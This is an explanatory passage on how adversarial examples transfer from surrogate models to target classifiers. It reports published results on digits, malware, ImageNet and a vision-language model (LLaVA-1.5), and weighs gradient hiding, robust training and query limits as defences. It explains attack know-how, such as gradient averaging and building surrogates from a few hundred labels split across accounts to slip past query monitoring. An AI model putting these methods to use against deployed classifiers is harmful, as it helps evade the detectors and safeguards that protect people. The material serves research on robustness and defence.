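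The measured error rates follow the same order. At ε = 2, the length of a perturbation that changes every pixel by about 0.07, the network misclassified 73% of images after a direct attack, 59% after an attack through the SVM and 8% after one through the ridge classifier. Across all pairs of differentiable models at ε = 1, alignment correlated at 0.91 with the ratio of transferred to direct errors. On Android malware, where the attacker could add up to five features to an app, the correlation was 0.69.

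If ε instead limits each component, the sign step raises the target's loss by ε times a sum of the absolute values of the target's derivatives, added where the two models agree on the sign and subtracted where they disagree. Agreement therefore matters more on pixels that strongly affect the target than at the edges of the image. That is probably why the chi-square score, which doesn't weight pixels by their effect on the target, ranked the surrogates badly.

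### Which surrogates work

Demontis and colleagues identify three influences on transfer: how vulnerable the target is, how complex the surrogate is, and how well the two align. They trained the surrogates on 5,900 digits with true labels, without querying the targets, and trained the targets on 5,900 different digits. The table shows the error rate that each surrogate's adversarial examples caused at ε = 2, averaged across all targets.

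| Surrogate | Weakly regularised | Strongly regularised |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 22% | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 51% |
| Ridge classifier | 21% | 43% |
| Radial SVM | 57% | 68% |
| Neural network | 56% | 66% |

The smoother version was the better surrogate in every row. A complex model fits the peculiarities of its training data, so its loss surface has many small bumps, and an attack can end on one that the target doesn't share. Two weakly regularised linear SVMs trained on different digits had an average alignment of 0.14, while two strongly regularised ones had 0.88. An attacker may therefore guess the target's type correctly and still have a poor surrogate.

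Smoothness also helps the defender. Under direct attack at ε = 1, the weakly regularised linear SVM misclassified 96% of images and the strongly regularised one 19%. In the formula, the smoother target has a smaller ‖∇ℓ‖, so an attack from any given surrogate does less damage. Comparing vulnerability by gradient size is valid only between models of the same type. Logistic regression had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable model.

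The formula also describes the slope only at the starting point. Defensive distillation makes that slope tiny, so the formula would predict almost no transfer, but attacks from a surrogate still worked on distilled networks. A small gradient protects a model only if it stays small over the whole distance the attacker can move the input.

An example that barely crosses the surrogate's boundary may fall just short of the target's. Demontis and colleagues therefore used the whole allowance ε to make the surrogate as confident as possible in the wrong answer.

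### Targets without a gradient

An attack on a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour rule succeeds if a step of at most ε in the surrogate's direction crosses the target's decision boundary. The formula wrongly predicts that no surrogate can affect these classifiers, because it depends on the target's gradient and they have ∇ℓ = 0 almost everywhere.

Whether a step crosses the decision boundary depends on a similar cosine. Suppose the nearest piece of the boundary is flat and at distance d from the input. A step of length ε, at an angle φ to the shortest path to that piece, crosses it once ε exceeds d/cos φ. For the nearest-neighbour rule, the shortest path is parallel to the line between the two training points on either side of that piece. For a tree, the shortest path changes only one feature.

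Suppose a tree tests only whether x₁ is below 0.5, and the input is (0.4, 0.4), so its distance to the boundary is d = 0.1. If the surrogate's gradient has direction (0.6, 0.8), a step along it crosses the boundary at ε = 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. A step in the direction (0.1, 0.995) needs ε = 1, and a step in the direction (−0.6, 0.8) never crosses. If ε instead limits the change in each component, the surrogate only has to get the sign of the gradient's x₁ component right, and any ε above 0.1 is enough.

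In Demontis and colleagues' experiment, the 30-tree random forests were the easiest targets at small perturbation sizes. At ε = 1, the forests misclassified 42% to 54% of the altered digits, while no differentiable target exceeded 28% under a transferred attack. The researchers found one tree that tested whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Tree training picks thresholds from values in the data, so the threshold for a pixel that is nearly always black in one class can be very close to black.

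An error rate of about 50% is what guessing between two classes would give. The choice of surrogate made little difference to the forests at ε = 1, so many other perturbations that change every pixel might have worked equally well. The direction of the perturbation did matter at ε = 5, where the best surrogates caused error rates of up to 78%.

The forests were much harder to evade on Android malware than on digits. The attacker could add at most 30 of 5,000 yes-or-no features to an app, and few of the trees tested the features that changed. When the surrogates were trained on a fifth of the available data, at most 15% of the altered apps got past a forest, compared with up to 94% for logistic regression. The forests had no gradient in either experiment, so the lack of one can't explain the difference.

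JPEG compression, one of the purifiers in the previous section, also has no useful gradient. Wang, Zheng and colleagues therefore compare purifiers by their response to noise. They raise or lower every pixel at random by 16/255, repeat this five times, and record which pixels of the purified image still depend on the noise. By this measure, JPEG shared sensitive regions with every other purifier they tested. At ε = 4/255, attacks computed through a diffusion purifier got past JPEG 82.2% of the time, compared with 35.8% and 39.4% for attacks computed through two simple blurring filters. The choice of surrogate therefore mattered a great deal, even though the target's purifier had no useful gradient. However, the classifier behind the purifier was the same in every case and did have a gradient.

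### Where transfer fails

The increase in the target's loss is proportional to ε, the limit on the size of the change, so transferred attacks weaken quickly when ε must be small. Direct attacks tolerate a small ε better because the gradient they use matches the target's exactly. Wang, Zheng and colleagues measured this on ImageNet photographs by computing attacks on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and testing them on three newer networks. They used only images that all the models classified correctly before the attack. OPS, the most successful attack in their comparison, averages the gradient over many randomly transformed and perturbed copies of the image.

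| Attacker's goal | ε | Plain iterative attack | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | 16/255 | 6.2% | 71.9% |
| Any wrong class | 4/255 | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| A chosen wrong class | 16/255 | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| A chosen wrong class | 4/255 | 0.0% | 0.3% |

At the smaller ε, both attacks still fooled ResNet-50 itself more than 96% of the time when any wrong class would do.

Forcing a chosen class is harder because the attacker has to reach one particular region of the input space, and the surrogate may have that region in a different place. Newer methods have narrowed the gap at large perturbation sizes. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks an attack that learns which image transformations to average over. This attack moved 84.3% of images into the chosen class on one vision transformer, a network that processes an image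 as a sequence of patches, but only 0.2% on an adversarially trained network. OPS moved 24.8% on the transformer and 45.2% on the adversarially trained network.

Robust training can also defeat transfer between models with the same structure. Wang, Zheng and colleagues report that adversarial examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 at ε = 4/255 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only 0.4% of the time. A direct attack fooled the trained network 32.2% of the time, so it was still vulnerable, but attacks using the ordinary network's gradient rarely exposed its errors.

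Transfer can also fail because of the surrogate's training data. A surrogate can learn from few examples if they are the right kind. Attacks built on Demontis and colleagues' strongly regularised SVM caused average error rates of 64% at ε = 2 when the SVM was trained on a fifth of the digits, and 69% when it was trained on all of them. Papernot and colleagues had earlier tried to train a surrogate on random noise, but this failed.

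A mismatch in input format can also make an attack fail. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) point out in *Defense That Attacks* that some image networks take brightness values from 0 to 255 and others take values from −1 to 1. A change of 16 brightness steps on the larger scale is about 0.125 on the smaller one. Adding 0.125 to an image on the larger scale changes almost nothing, while adding 16 on the smaller scale would wipe out the picture. An attacker who notices the mismatch can easily correct it, but a tester who doesn't notice could mistake the failed attack for robustness.

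### Transfer between recent image models

The benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues covers more than a hundred transfer attacks, most of them computed on ResNet-50 at ε = 16/255. A plain iterative attack fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time but a vision transformer only 7.5% of the time. A single sign step, though much weaker on ResNet-50, fooled the transformer 11.9% of the time, and OPS, another attack in the benchmark, fooled it 90.6% of the time.

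The formula suggests why averaging helps so much. If the surrogate's gradient is the sum of a part of length 1 that other models share and a perpendicular part of length 3 that is specific to the surrogate, the cosine between the whole gradient and the shared part is 1/√10, or about 0.32. Averaging the gradient over nine altered copies of the image shrinks the surrogate-specific part to a length of about 1 if that part points in an unrelated direction each time, which raises the cosine to 1/√2, or about 0.71. In practice the copies are not fully independent, so the gain per copy is smaller.

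The benchmark's success rates include images that the target would have misclassified without an attack. This matters most for the adversarially trained network, where even the plain iterative attack had a success rate of 39.7%. The weakest attacks did about as well, so the perturbation probably didn't cause most of those errors.

Adversarial training affects how well a model works as a surrogate, as well as how robust it is as a target. Awad and colleagues adversarially trained 36 network designs, tested transfer between some of them and their ordinary counterparts, and concluded that adversarially trained networks make better surrogates for both kinds of target. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) ran nine attacks across 181 models and found that the attacker does best when the surrogate and target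 are either both defended or both undefended. The table shows the target's average error rate on ImageNet photographs in both studies.

| Surrogate | Target | Awad and colleagues, ε = 16/255 | Fenaux and colleagues, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 67.1% | 57.4% |
| Defended | Ordinary | 73.4% | 32.4% |
| Ordinary | Defended | 51.9% | 30.0% |
| Defended | Defended | 86.8% | 32.6% |

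The studies agree that a defended surrogate is better against a defended target. They disagree about ordinary targets, possibly because they used different perturbation sizes. Awad and colleagues found that, in a photograph of an ostrich, an adversarially trained network relied on the head, body and legs, while an ordinary one relied more on feather texture and patches of background. Changing large shapes enough to fool an ordinary network may take an ε of 16/255, whereas 4/255 is enough to disrupt texture. This explanation is tentative because the studies also used different attacks and surrogates.

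Awad and colleagues got the 86.8% by attacking their networks with changes eight times as large as the 2/255 they had trained them to withstand. Networks of these types also misclassified roughly 31% to 41% of unaltered images. In Fenaux and colleagues' tests, defended targets had an error rate of 28.3% without an attack, so attacks made with even the matching surrogate added only about four percentage points.

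The gain from matching was greater on CIFAR-10, at ε = 8/255. The best attack from an undefended surrogate raised a defended target's error rate by 4.6 percentage points, while the best from a defended surrogate raised it by 17.2. Defenders testing only against undefended surrogates would have underestimated the damage by a factor of nearly four. Making the surrogate more robust still did not consistently strengthen the attack.

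Similar patterns appear in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images by passing them through a visual encoder and giving the output to a language model. Wang, Zheng and colleagues attacked versions of it that differed only in the encoder. At ε = 4/255, examples made with CLIP, an ordinary encoder, caused wrong answers at most 0.6% of the time when the target used a robustly trained encoder. Examples made with one robust encoder and tested on another succeeded 6.0% to 11.8% of the time. Direct attacks on the robust encoders succeeded only 12.8% to 13.8% of the time, so the best transferred attacks were nearly as good. These figures are weak evidence about attacks on someone else's system, because the surrogate and target had the same language model.

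### Does hiding the gradient cost the attacker enough?

Hiding gradients doesn't remove a model's errors, but a defender can still argue that it's worthwhile. An attacker without the parameters has to build a surrogate or search for adversarial inputs by querying the model, and can't count on making the model predict a chosen wrong class. Building the surrogate from the model's labels also takes queries, which the defender can limit, charge for and monitor. Fenaux and colleagues accept much of this argument. They write that secrecy prevents white-box attacks and that query limits can largely counter black-box ones, though they didn't test query limits.

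On photographs, at ε = 4/255, a direct attack on an ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded every time, while the best transferred attack on the three other networks succeeded 14.3% of the time. Hiding the parameters is therefore a serious obstacle for an attacker who must disguise one particular image with a small change.

Query limits are less of an obstacle, at least for simple tasks. Surrogates built from 800 labels were enough to fool the digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. At a limit of 100 queries a day, one account could collect those labels in eight days, or eight accounts in one day. Papernot and colleagues note that colluding users who divide the queries are hard to detect, but they did not test this against a monitoring system.

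An attacker does need more labels for a harder task. For a classifier of 43 kinds of traffic signs in colour, Papernot and colleagues began with up to 1,000 images instead of 100. By the same count as for digits, six rounds of doubling take 64,000 labels, which a service is much more likely to notice. Adversarial images made with the surrogates fooled the target 64.24% to 69.03% of the time at ε = 0.3. A surrogate that started from 500 images, and so needed half as many labels, did about as well as the others despite being less accurate.

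Limits work better against direct query attacks, which start again for every input. With the same limit of 100 queries a day, an attack that needs 500 queries would take one account five days per image.

Query limits and monitoring can't stop an attacker from building a surrogate without querying the target, because the target receives nothing until the finished example arrives. Demontis and colleagues used such surrogates, as did the researchers in the 2025 and 2026 image studies. The attacker does need suitable data, and Fenaux and colleagues argue that training data usually come from public sources. That is reasonable for photographs, where researchers can also download finished models, but much less likely for a bank's fraud detector, whose records and features are private. Demontis and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the features, and they trained their surrogates on data from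 the same collection as the targets' data.

Hiding the type of model protects a classifier less. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, attack success rates against the same target had an average standard deviation of only about four percentage points across different kinds of surrogate.

Fenaux and colleagues also calculated how much a defender gains by hiding whether a model has a defence. They treated this as a game in which the attacker chooses a surrogate and the defender chooses a target, and compared the results when both choose in secret and when the defender announces its choice. Secrecy lowered the target's error rate by at most 1.04 percentage points, and made no difference in 7 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset. When the attacker could also choose the attack, the benefit was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10.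 To gain those 0.18 points, the defender would have to use an undefended model about 12% of the time so that the attacker couldn't be sure which surrogate to choose.

A low success rate may also be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly, such as a spammer. If each altered file has a 14.3% chance of getting through and the outcomes are independent, at least one of ten files will get through about 79% of the time.
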